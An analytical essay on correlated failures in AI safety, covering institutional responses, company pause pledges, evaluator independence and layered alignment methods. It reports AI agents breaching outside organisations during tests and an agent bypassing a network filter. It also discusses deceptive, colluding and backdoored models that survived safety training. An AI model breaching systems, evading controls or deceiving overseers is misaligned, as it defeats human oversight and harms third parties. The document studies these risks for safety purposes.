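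It is less clear that anyone will maintain this ability. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would wind down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The first COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the United States used this technology. Soares had bet against the machinery being built and maintained, and the American record supports him on maintenance.

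Carlsmith countered the example of the pandemic with the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage but provoked a stronger reaction. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released little radiation, but American regulators approved no construction of new reactors between 1978 and 2012. After the Chernobyl explosion of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

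The accidents caused only part of the reaction, and the reaction was not worldwide. American power companies had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast. France kept building them, and the last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000. Caution in only some countries still helps with nuclear power, because a country that closes its reactors lowers its own risk. It helps much less against misaligned AI, since one country that carries on could be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

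Few people would call the reaction against nuclear power competent, either. Some countries burned more coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity. Carlsmith sees some hope in this kind of incompetence. He points out that people are suspicious of technologies that seem new, frightening or ethically strange, such as nuclear power and cloning, and that small accidents, including those with self-driving cars, can bring a strong backlash and intense regulation. He also expects delays before wide deployment to come mostly from bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, without anyone being especially responsible about alignment.

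The competence premise therefore supports doom only if institutions err by being too permissive. In the model of two worlds, with a 10 percent chance of a competent world and three necessary safeguards, survival was 7.4 percent likely. Suppose now that one in five incompetent worlds overreacts to something and bans advanced AI for good. Survival then rises to about 25 percent.

"For good" is a large assumption, because a ban can lapse when the panic behind it fades. Bensinger argued that a temporary ban only postpones the problem. A panicked government might shut down the most careful company instead. To solve the problem, a ban driven by fear would have to be both broad and lasting, and the reaction to nuclear technology was neither.

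### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argued that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster, and wrongly expect them to sleepwalk into it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, which programmers corrected before 2000.

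Schubert suspects two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people don't distinguish predictions from warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts. A prediction of disaster may move people more than a warning does, and if they then prevent the disaster, they falsify the prediction. This applies to the dispute over AI catastrophe, since people who publish high estimates of doom generally hope to be proved wrong.

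Readers replied by citing disasters that people had seen coming, including climate change, the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. Schubert agreed that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but claimed that they expect this more often than it happens. He offered this as one consideration that others might outweigh. Nobody has assembled a representative sample of old warnings to test his claim, and doing so would be difficult. Any such sample would also leave out dangers that kill everyone, because no one would be left to record them.

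Schubert thinks sleepwalking is more likely when people can't see the danger in time or can't do much about it. The Y2K bug had a known date, cause and remedy. Misaligned AI has no known date or agreed remedy, but there have been prominent warnings about it for years. How far Schubert's point applies to AI depends on whether misaligned systems misbehave visibly while people can still stop them. Carlsmith expects this and Soares mostly doesn't, so their disagreement about institutions partly comes from their disagreement about how abruptly AI becomes dangerous.

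### How a few cases move the estimate

A simple calculation shows how much examples like these can change an estimate. Take again the model in which the rate of success is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that three required tasks all succeed with probability 1/4. Each observed failure makes low rates more probable, and each success makes high rates more probable. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives

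P(next three all succeed) = (s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3) / [(s + f + 2)(s + f + 3)(s + f + 4)]

| Cases observed | Chance that the next task succeeds | Chance that the next three all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1/4 (25%) |
| 3 failures | 20% | 1/35 (2.9%) |
| 2 failures, 1 success | 40% | 4/35 (11.4%) |
| 3 failures, 3 successes | 50% | 1/6 (16.7%) |
| 3 successes | 80% | 4/7 (57.1%) |

Three failures cut the chance of survival from 25 percent to under 3 percent. Adding three successes raises it to only 17 percent, even though the next task is again as likely to succeed as to fail. Most of the original 25 percent came from the possibility that institutions almost always succeed, which a mixed record makes very unlikely.

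The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. An optimist might choose the early American handling of COVID-19 tests, the failure to end gain-of-function research and the development of the vaccines, and count the vaccines as the one success, which gives 11.4 percent. A pessimist who replaced the vaccines with the cancelled messenger RNA projects would count three failures and get 2.9 percent. If survival requires three such successes, the chance of doom is just below 90 percent for the optimist and about 97 percent for the pessimist.

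These cases also carry less information than the formula assumes. All of them come from one pandemic, and most involve one government, so they overlap. People also tend to remember and cite cases because they are failures, so these examples reveal little about how often institutions fail. As a rough correction, counting each failure as half a case raises the pessimist's 2.9 percent to 6.9 percent.

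A more basic problem is that the formula treats every case as a sample of the same underlying ability. Under the incentive version, institutions should do well at some tasks and badly at others, so only cases with similar incentives should be counted. Under the novelty version, only first encounters with a danger are relevant, and there are few of them. A narrower premise is more plausible but has less evidence behind it, so its estimate should stay closer to the starting point.

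### The response to the 2026 intrusions

Carlsmith suggested pinning the disagreement down to specific predictions. Soares imagined a company that finds its AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer appear, although critics warn that this hides the problem without removing it. Carlsmith thought that the heads of the leading laboratories would react far more strongly than this if they saw such plans. He was less sure how they would react to less blatant signs.

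Less blatant incidents came to light in July 2026. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its own AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Nobody had seen an AI planning human extinction, but AI systems had attacked real targets outside their tests.

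Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release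 of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Soares had predicted that a warning shot probably wouldn't noticeably slow the momentum behind AI research, but these pauses slowed it at least a little. They came within weeks, whereas the executive order on gain-of-function research came five years after the pandemic began. They also delayed products in a very competitive market.

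The rest of the record supports his view better. The September incident happened about two months after the first attack, so the early measures had not been enough. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with limits on access, on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on its own scale. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again.

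Government did less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the example of the two companies, a promise like this would be enough if each preferred mutual care to racing alone, but useless if each preferred to race alone. American states had already gone further. California enacted a law on the safety of the most advanced models in September 2025, and New York had completed its own, the RAISE Act, by April 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both laws came before the July intrusions, so they are evidence that some legislatures can act in advance, but not evidence of how legislatures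 respond to a warning shot.

The broad version of the premise fits this record badly, since a generally incompetent company would be unlikely to have noticed the problem, published a report and delayed a product. The incentive version fits fairly well. The victims were identifiable organisations, and a company that breaks into them risks lawsuits and losing its customers' trust, so it had some incentive to be cautious. The novelty version remains nearly untested, because these failures were survivable and the companies could learn from them.

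Whether the response counts as a success is a matter of judgement, and the answer affects the calculation above. Someone who starts with two failures and one success has an 11.4 percent chance that three tasks all succeed. Counting the response as a success raises that to 17.9 percent, and counting it as a failure lowers it to 7.1 percent. Either change should probably be smaller, because the intrusions did far less than the trillion dollars of damage that Carlsmith and Soares had in mind, and by early October only about two months had passed since the first disclosures.

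## Shared causes of failure in governments and AI companies

Several safeguards could fail together because of general incompetence or because of a more specific shared cause. Competition between companies, a contractor that several of them use, misplaced trust in other people's work and a small pool of experts may each weaken several safeguards at once. Analysts of AI risk can consider each of these causes separately, as nuclear engineers do. Specific causes are easier to check than general incompetence, and they usually affect only some of the safeguards.

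### Competition and the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment.

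Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no single developer can achieve what all of them could achieve together. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

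The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay a highly capable model. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own measures are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when rivals are close and even one is careless. Version 3.4 of the policy, published in July 2026, still had an appendix on competitors.

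One company's haste can therefore release another from its commitment. Suppose two companies would each be willing to pause with a probability of 70 percent, independently of each other. If they make unconditional promises, both pause 49 percent of the time and at least one pauses 91 percent of the time. If each pauses only when it knows that the other will, both still pause 49 percent of the time, but otherwise neither does. The condition does no harm if safety requires both companies to stop, but it does a lot of harm if one careful company could prevent a catastrophe on its own, for instance by using the time to solve alignment.

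Conditional promises may also be easier to make. If knowing that its rival would also stop raised each company's chance of pausing from 70 to 85 percent, both would pause 72 percent of the time. The two racing companies in the earlier example lack only a credible promise of this kind from each other.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades the nonprofit publishes twice a year, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some companies cited competitors' behaviour. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a slowdown, but none offered to stop first. According to the institute, each wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms outsiders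 could verify.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for its revision besides competition. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, and some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without government help. A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise away key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 show that competition doesn't prevent every unilateral delay, but they lasted weeks, and solving a hard alignment problem could take years.

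Regulation could remove the pressure by binding every company at once. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But governments face similar pressure, since a country that restrains its AI industry may lose growth and influence to one that doesn't. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth and that safety discussions had not gained traction at the US federal level. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October 2026 that President Trump intended to let AI companies police themselves because he was unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market.

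Competition with their own rivals may thus lead companies to wait for rules and governments to hold those rules back. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the institute's grades that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The evidence about companies is better because Anthropic wrote the condition into its policy, whereas the evidence about governments is mostly a company's account and press reports about one administration. California and New York passed their laws in the same competitive climate, so competition doesn't always prevent regulation.

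Competition can also spread good practices. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. GovAI regards such company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The appendix to Anthropic's new policy keeps some of this effect. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

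### One contractor and four companies

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began the review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs that uncovered three intrusions of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that all three involved the test environment of one outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left them with it.

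Meta and OpenAI then confirmed that Irregular had run the tests in which their models got into outside systems. In August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* quoted the firm as calling the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Google came last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular said that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. The attack on Hugging Face and an incident in the British government's own tests of an Anthropic model had other causes.

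This is the clearest documented example of a shared cause in the AI industry. Four competitors, each with its own safety staff, depended on the same supplier for part of their testing, and one kind of mistake affected them all. Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is evidence about how companies manage suppliers, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models. She is right that the cases shouldn't count as four independent observations. But Anthropic also failed to catch the supplier's mistake. It admitted that both firms could have checked the connections before testing, watched the records as the tests ran and read them more thoroughly afterwards. Its earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them until late July.

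Nobody outside Irregular can tell how widespread the shared cause was. The firm declined to say whether it had affected other clients, and its later account of the incidents gave no total, only "several" and "a handful". Irregular also argued that the cases were not materially separate because the activity came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic had described three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Nuclear engineers make the same distinction when they count how many components one cause has disabled. An analyst estimating a beta factor for test contractors would need to know how many clients had the fault and how many didn't, and Irregular has published neither number.

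The connection through Irregular probably also helped spread the warning. Anthropic notified the firm on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers at about the same time. Anthropic's review may have prompted those warnings, although Irregular may already have been investigating. The public found out more slowly because the four companies disclosed separately over seven weeks.

### Each side counts on the other

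Soares described another shared cause in his 2022 post. He thought many people expect things to go well in whichever part of the problem they know least. In his view, technical researchers know their own field is in a bad state but assume policy people have theirs under control, and policy people assume the reverse. He called this a kind of Gell-Mann amnesia, the novelist Michael Crichton's name for noticing a newspaper's mistakes about one's own subject and then trusting it on everything else. A reader replied that each side seemed to be relying on the other to succeed, and to imagine this happening in ways the other side thought unlikely.

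Such reliance could do a lot of harm. Suppose that technical researchers and policy people would each have a 30 percent chance of success if they worked as though nobody else would help, but only 20 percent if each counted on the other. If either success were enough for survival, the chance of survival would fall from 51 to 36 percent. If survival needed both, it would fall from 9 to 4 percent, and the reliance would also be mistaken, because neither side's success could make up for the other's failure.

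The evidence for this among technical and policy people is two impressions, which a survey could easily test by asking each group how likely it thinks the other is to succeed. Companies and governments offer a partial parallel. When Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy, it knew that one company could probably not provide some of the later safeguards, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable states. It hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time those safeguards were needed. In 2026 it reported that government action had been slow. That same year, six technology companies agreed to the voluntary accord with the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), this signalled that there would be no government regulation for now.

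Chinese companies may depend on their government even more. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published no safety frameworks, and it attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. It calls deference to government guidance in planning for highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

These examples differ from what Soares described. Anthropic said openly that it needed help and changed its plans when the help didn't come, so it was not under a comfortable illusion. The American government may leave safety to companies because it wants growth or doubts the danger, without believing the companies have the problem under control. Mutual reliance is a plausible cause of shared failure, but nobody has shown that it explains much.

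### The same tests and the same people

Governments learn about new models largely from the companies that make them. According to NPR, no law requires companies to have outsiders evaluate their models. The European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers. California and New York require companies to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but the companies are still describing their own work. If a company's test misses a dangerous ability, the mistake can mislead its managers, regulators and the public at once. Britain is a partial exception because its AI Security Institute runs its own tests. In August, the institute published a detailed account of incidents during them.

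Outside evaluators are supposed to prevent this, but there are only a few dozen worldwide, and the companies decide how much access they get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". All evaluators therefore face the same pressure to work quickly and stay on good terms with the companies.

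Evaluators also have personal and financial ties to AI companies. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an evaluator, disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company staff. It takes no payment from the companies beyond access to their models and free use of their products, but it acknowledged that this access gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical post by a researcher, describes further cases. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job while helping to assess it. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI joined METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026, had received an investment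 from Anthropic in 2025.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 covers whether evaluation staff work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. He documents ties between evaluators and companies, some from the evaluators' own disclosures, but doesn't show that any tie changed a finding.

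Financial ties can have the same effect as friendship. In September Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with it to promote Anthropic's AI tools, to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic thought that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this kind of dependence with the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. They add that studies of financial auditing find that auditors with such incentives are systematically biased towards results that suit management. These studies are the best available evidence that similar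 ties could bias AI evaluations, though they come from another industry.

Even partial overlap in what reviewers miss can undo much of the benefit of having several. Suppose a company's testers, an outside evaluator and a government office each overlook a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time. If they are independent, all three overlook it 0.8 percent of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a test or assumption that all three share, the chance that all three overlook it rises to about 10 percent under the beta-factor formula. Three independent reviewers who each missed the flaw 45 percent of the time would all miss it slightly less often.

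This calculation favours outsiders, but they may be worse reviewers than it assumes. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. An evaluator with no ties and little knowledge might miss the flaw nearly every time. The example's assumption that half of the misses have a shared cause is also invented. If only a tenth did, all three connected reviewers would overlook the flaw about 2.6 percent of the time, and independent reviewers would have to be nearly as good to match them.

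A dispute at OpenAI suggests that connections can also be too weak. In October the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and repeated its commitment to placing outside assessors inside the company. If staff became afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators would depend even more on what the company chose to show them.

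### Do safety grades rise and fall together?

The AI Safety Index offers something close to a measurement. A panel of seven experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators, which the institute groups into six domains, and its averaged grades for July 2026 were:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
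| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A company that does well at assessing risks also tends to have better governance and to publish more. Converting the letter grades into numbers on the index's own scale gives correlations between pairs of domains that range from 0.60 to 0.97 and average about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

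Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the three leading companies and the other six. Among the other six, the average correlation is only about 0.5, and existential safety is excluded because all six fail it. The grades for current harms, which depend partly on how models perform in standard safety tests, are almost uncorrelated with the rest. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each get a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. With so few companies, one changed grade could shift any of these figures considerably.

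The panel's methods may also create some of the correlation. Reviewers could grade several domains, so their impression of a company in one might have influenced their grades in another. They also relied mainly on public information, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. A secretive company will tend to get low grades everywhere. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the institute's survey. The institute also couldn't verify what companies said about themselves, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's intrusions came to light.

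At best, the grades show that some companies take more care than others across most of their safety work. They don't show that a company's safeguards would fail at the same moment, or even that highly graded safeguards would work. This pattern would be encouraging if one careful company in the lead could secure a good outcome, because that company would probably have most of what it needed, but it would help much less if one careless company could cause disaster, because three of the nine companies have failing grades overall.

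### When one failure strengthens another safeguard

A visible failure in one place can make people work harder to prevent failures elsewhere. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. After Enron collapsed, the United States Congress in 2002 created a public board to oversee auditors and barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

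Responses like these make failures less correlated, and can even make the correlation negative. Suppose companies' own testing has a 50 percent chance of being good enough, and governments pass an adequate law 20 percent of the time if it is, but 60 percent of the time if it visibly fails. The law then has an overall chance of 40 percent. If either safeguard is enough on its own, humanity is protected 80 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if the two were independent. If both are needed, it is protected only 10 percent of the time instead of 20.

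After the intrusions of 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Both companies then increased their work with outside evaluators, and the White House accord included a pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator. Law has also offset some of the effect of competition. The Future of Life Institute found that as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, five companies published fuller safety frameworks, including the four that had weakened their promises to pause, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

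A compensating response is possible only if people survive the failure and notice it. The organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions, so without its review nobody would have known to respond. If Yudkowsky is right about the first critical try, the responses that matter must come after earlier, smaller failures.

The new safeguard can also have the same weakness as the old one. Irregular was an outside firm hired to test models. If companies respond to its mistake by hiring more outside evaluators from the same small field, on terms the companies set, they will depend less on one contractor but just as much on the field. A legal duty with independent funding would do more, because evaluators could then refuse a four-day test without losing access to the next model.

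### Which links the evidence supports

| Shared cause | Safeguards it connects | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition between companies | Different companies' promises to pause | Strong: Anthropic's policy makes delay depend on its rivals |
| Competition between countries | Company caution and national regulation | Moderate: company statements and press reports, while some American states legislated anyway |
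| A shared contractor | Cybersecurity testing at four companies | Strong: Anthropic and Irregular both confirm the link, but its full extent is unknown |
| Mutual reliance | Technical work and policy | Weak: two people's impressions and a partial parallel |
| Shared experts and funding | Company tests, outside evaluation and regulation | Mixed: the ties are on record, but their effect on findings is not |
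| A company's general level of care | Most of that company's safety work | Moderate: grades move together, partly because of how reviewers assign them |

The two strongest links connect safeguards of the same kind, promises with promises and tests with tests. Soares's argument depends on a broader cause, one that affects alignment research, company behaviour and government. The evidence for such broad links is weaker. If survival requires all three groups to succeed, weaker links between them make it less likely, and they make it more likely only if one group's success can make up for another's failure.

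## Shared weaknesses of technical safety methods

Alignment researchers once talked mainly about finding a single solution. Many now favour defence in depth, combining several imperfect methods so that when one fails another still prevents harm. Disaster is more likely if these methods share a weakness, so the prospects of technical work depend partly on how often different methods fail in the same situations.

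### Layers with holes

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) finds versions of layered protection in older industries such as nuclear power, aviation, chemical manufacturing and biosecurity. In psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when holes in all the slices line up.

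The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, applies the same picture to AI. It compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective. Its case for layers rests largely on the flaws it finds in individual safeguards. Training a model on human approval teaches it useful behaviour but can also make it flatter or deceive people. Content filters work well against accidental harm, but attackers can get around them. Algorithms that remove dangerous knowledge from a model are unreliable and can damage its other abilities.

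Companies also endorse defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it for preventing misuse (Dung and Mai, 2026, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that this approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about risks to society as a whole. The report also defines the layers as independent, an assumption that would need checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

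Dung and Mai show how much the risk left by combining safety methods depends on whether the methods fail independently. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 10 percent of the time, which is worse than using a single method that fails 1 percent of the time.

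Even then the risk is only 10 percent, so someone who thinks technical work will almost certainly fail needs a reason to expect each method to fail. Correlation only prevents many mediocre methods from adding up to a very good one.

### Seven methods and seven ways to fail

To find out which weaknesses AI safety methods share, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of aligning a system through its training or design:

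- **Learning from human feedback:** People rate a system's answers, and training pushes it towards answers that they rate highly.
- **Learning from AI feedback:** An AI system does the rating, following rules that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** A weaker supervisor trains a more capable system, in the hope that the system will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
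- **Representation engineering:** Researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alter it to change how the system behaves.
- **Scientist AI:** Developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- **Iterated amplification:** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

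They then asked whether each method would have a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions:

- **Safety tax:** Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the method costs.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** Early in their development, systems start pretending to share human goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people who use some of them to check others.
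- **Emergent misalignment:** Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a system behave badly in many other situations.
- **Evaluation:** Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** Systems carry what they learned in alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

Their answers are below, where "yes" means that the condition threatens the method:

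| Method | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
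| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Learning from AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and learning from human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three fine-tune a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and need a supervisor who can tell good answers from bad ones. Human feedback, for example, stops working once a system makes claims that the raters can't check.

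Dung and Mai's table doesn't always match their text. In the table, deception and collusion are not weaknesses of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Their conclusions are consistent with the text, since they name debate and Scientist AI as the only methods that early deception might not threaten. The table also marks capability as unclear for Scientist AI, while in the text they count it as a weakness, because even a chatbot without goals could be dangerous if it were capable enough. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, and Dung and Mai have less reason to recommend it as one of the methods with the fewest weaknesses.

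These entries are judgements based on how each method works, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They didn't train systems to see which methods fail together. They also left out monitoring, testing and government controls, which they think could strengthen a layered defence because these measures work so differently.

A shared weakness doesn't make methods perfectly correlated. Suppose that a dangerous condition arises 20 percent of the time, and that when it does, three methods each fail half the time, independently of one another. They never fail otherwise. Each method then fails 10 percent of the time, and all three fail together 2.5 percent of the time. That is 25 times as often as if their failures were fully independent, but only a quarter as often as if they were perfectly correlated.

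There is some experimental evidence that safety methods can all miss the same fault. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a hidden "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Training on human feedback, on examples of good behaviour and against attacks did not remove the backdoor, even in combination. The evidence is limited because the researchers had put the backdoor there deliberately.

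Dung and Mai's most hopeful suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation threatens both methods. But both could also fail if two conditions arose together, for example if collusion defeated debate while deception defeated representation engineering. A large jump in ability might make both conditions more likely. Using representation engineering during training might also teach systems to deceive more effectively. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that anyone has trained through debate.

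### The safety tax and competing companies

The methods that share the most weaknesses are also the cheapest for companies to use. Companies already train their models on feedback because this makes the models more pleasant and useful to customers. Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification requires a person to break down every task. Dung and Mai expect private companies to reject such methods for fear of falling behind their rivals.

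Competition therefore affects technical safety as well as promises to pause. A company in a race will tend to choose safety methods that fit its existing training process, and these are likely to fail under the same conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes smaller drawbacks of safety measures that companies already face. Filters use extra computing power, and confining an AI agent so that it can't act directly on the world keeps it from doing some of the work that customers want.

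Two conditions in Dung and Mai's table together threaten all seven methods, though no single condition does. Dangerous generalisation threatens every method except Scientist AI, and an unwillingness to accept the safety tax threatens Scientist AI.

The example of three methods with a shared weakness shows how competition could lead companies to choose less effective protection. All three methods failed together 2.5 percent of the time. Suppose a company can add a fourth method that also fails 10 percent of the time. If the new method is cheap and shares the weakness, the risk falls to 1.25 percent. If it is expensive but fails for unrelated reasons, the risk falls to 0.25 percent. Even if the expensive method failed 40 percent of the time, still for unrelated reasons, the risk would fall to 1 percent, lower than with the cheap method. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that research should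 often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable methods with common ones.

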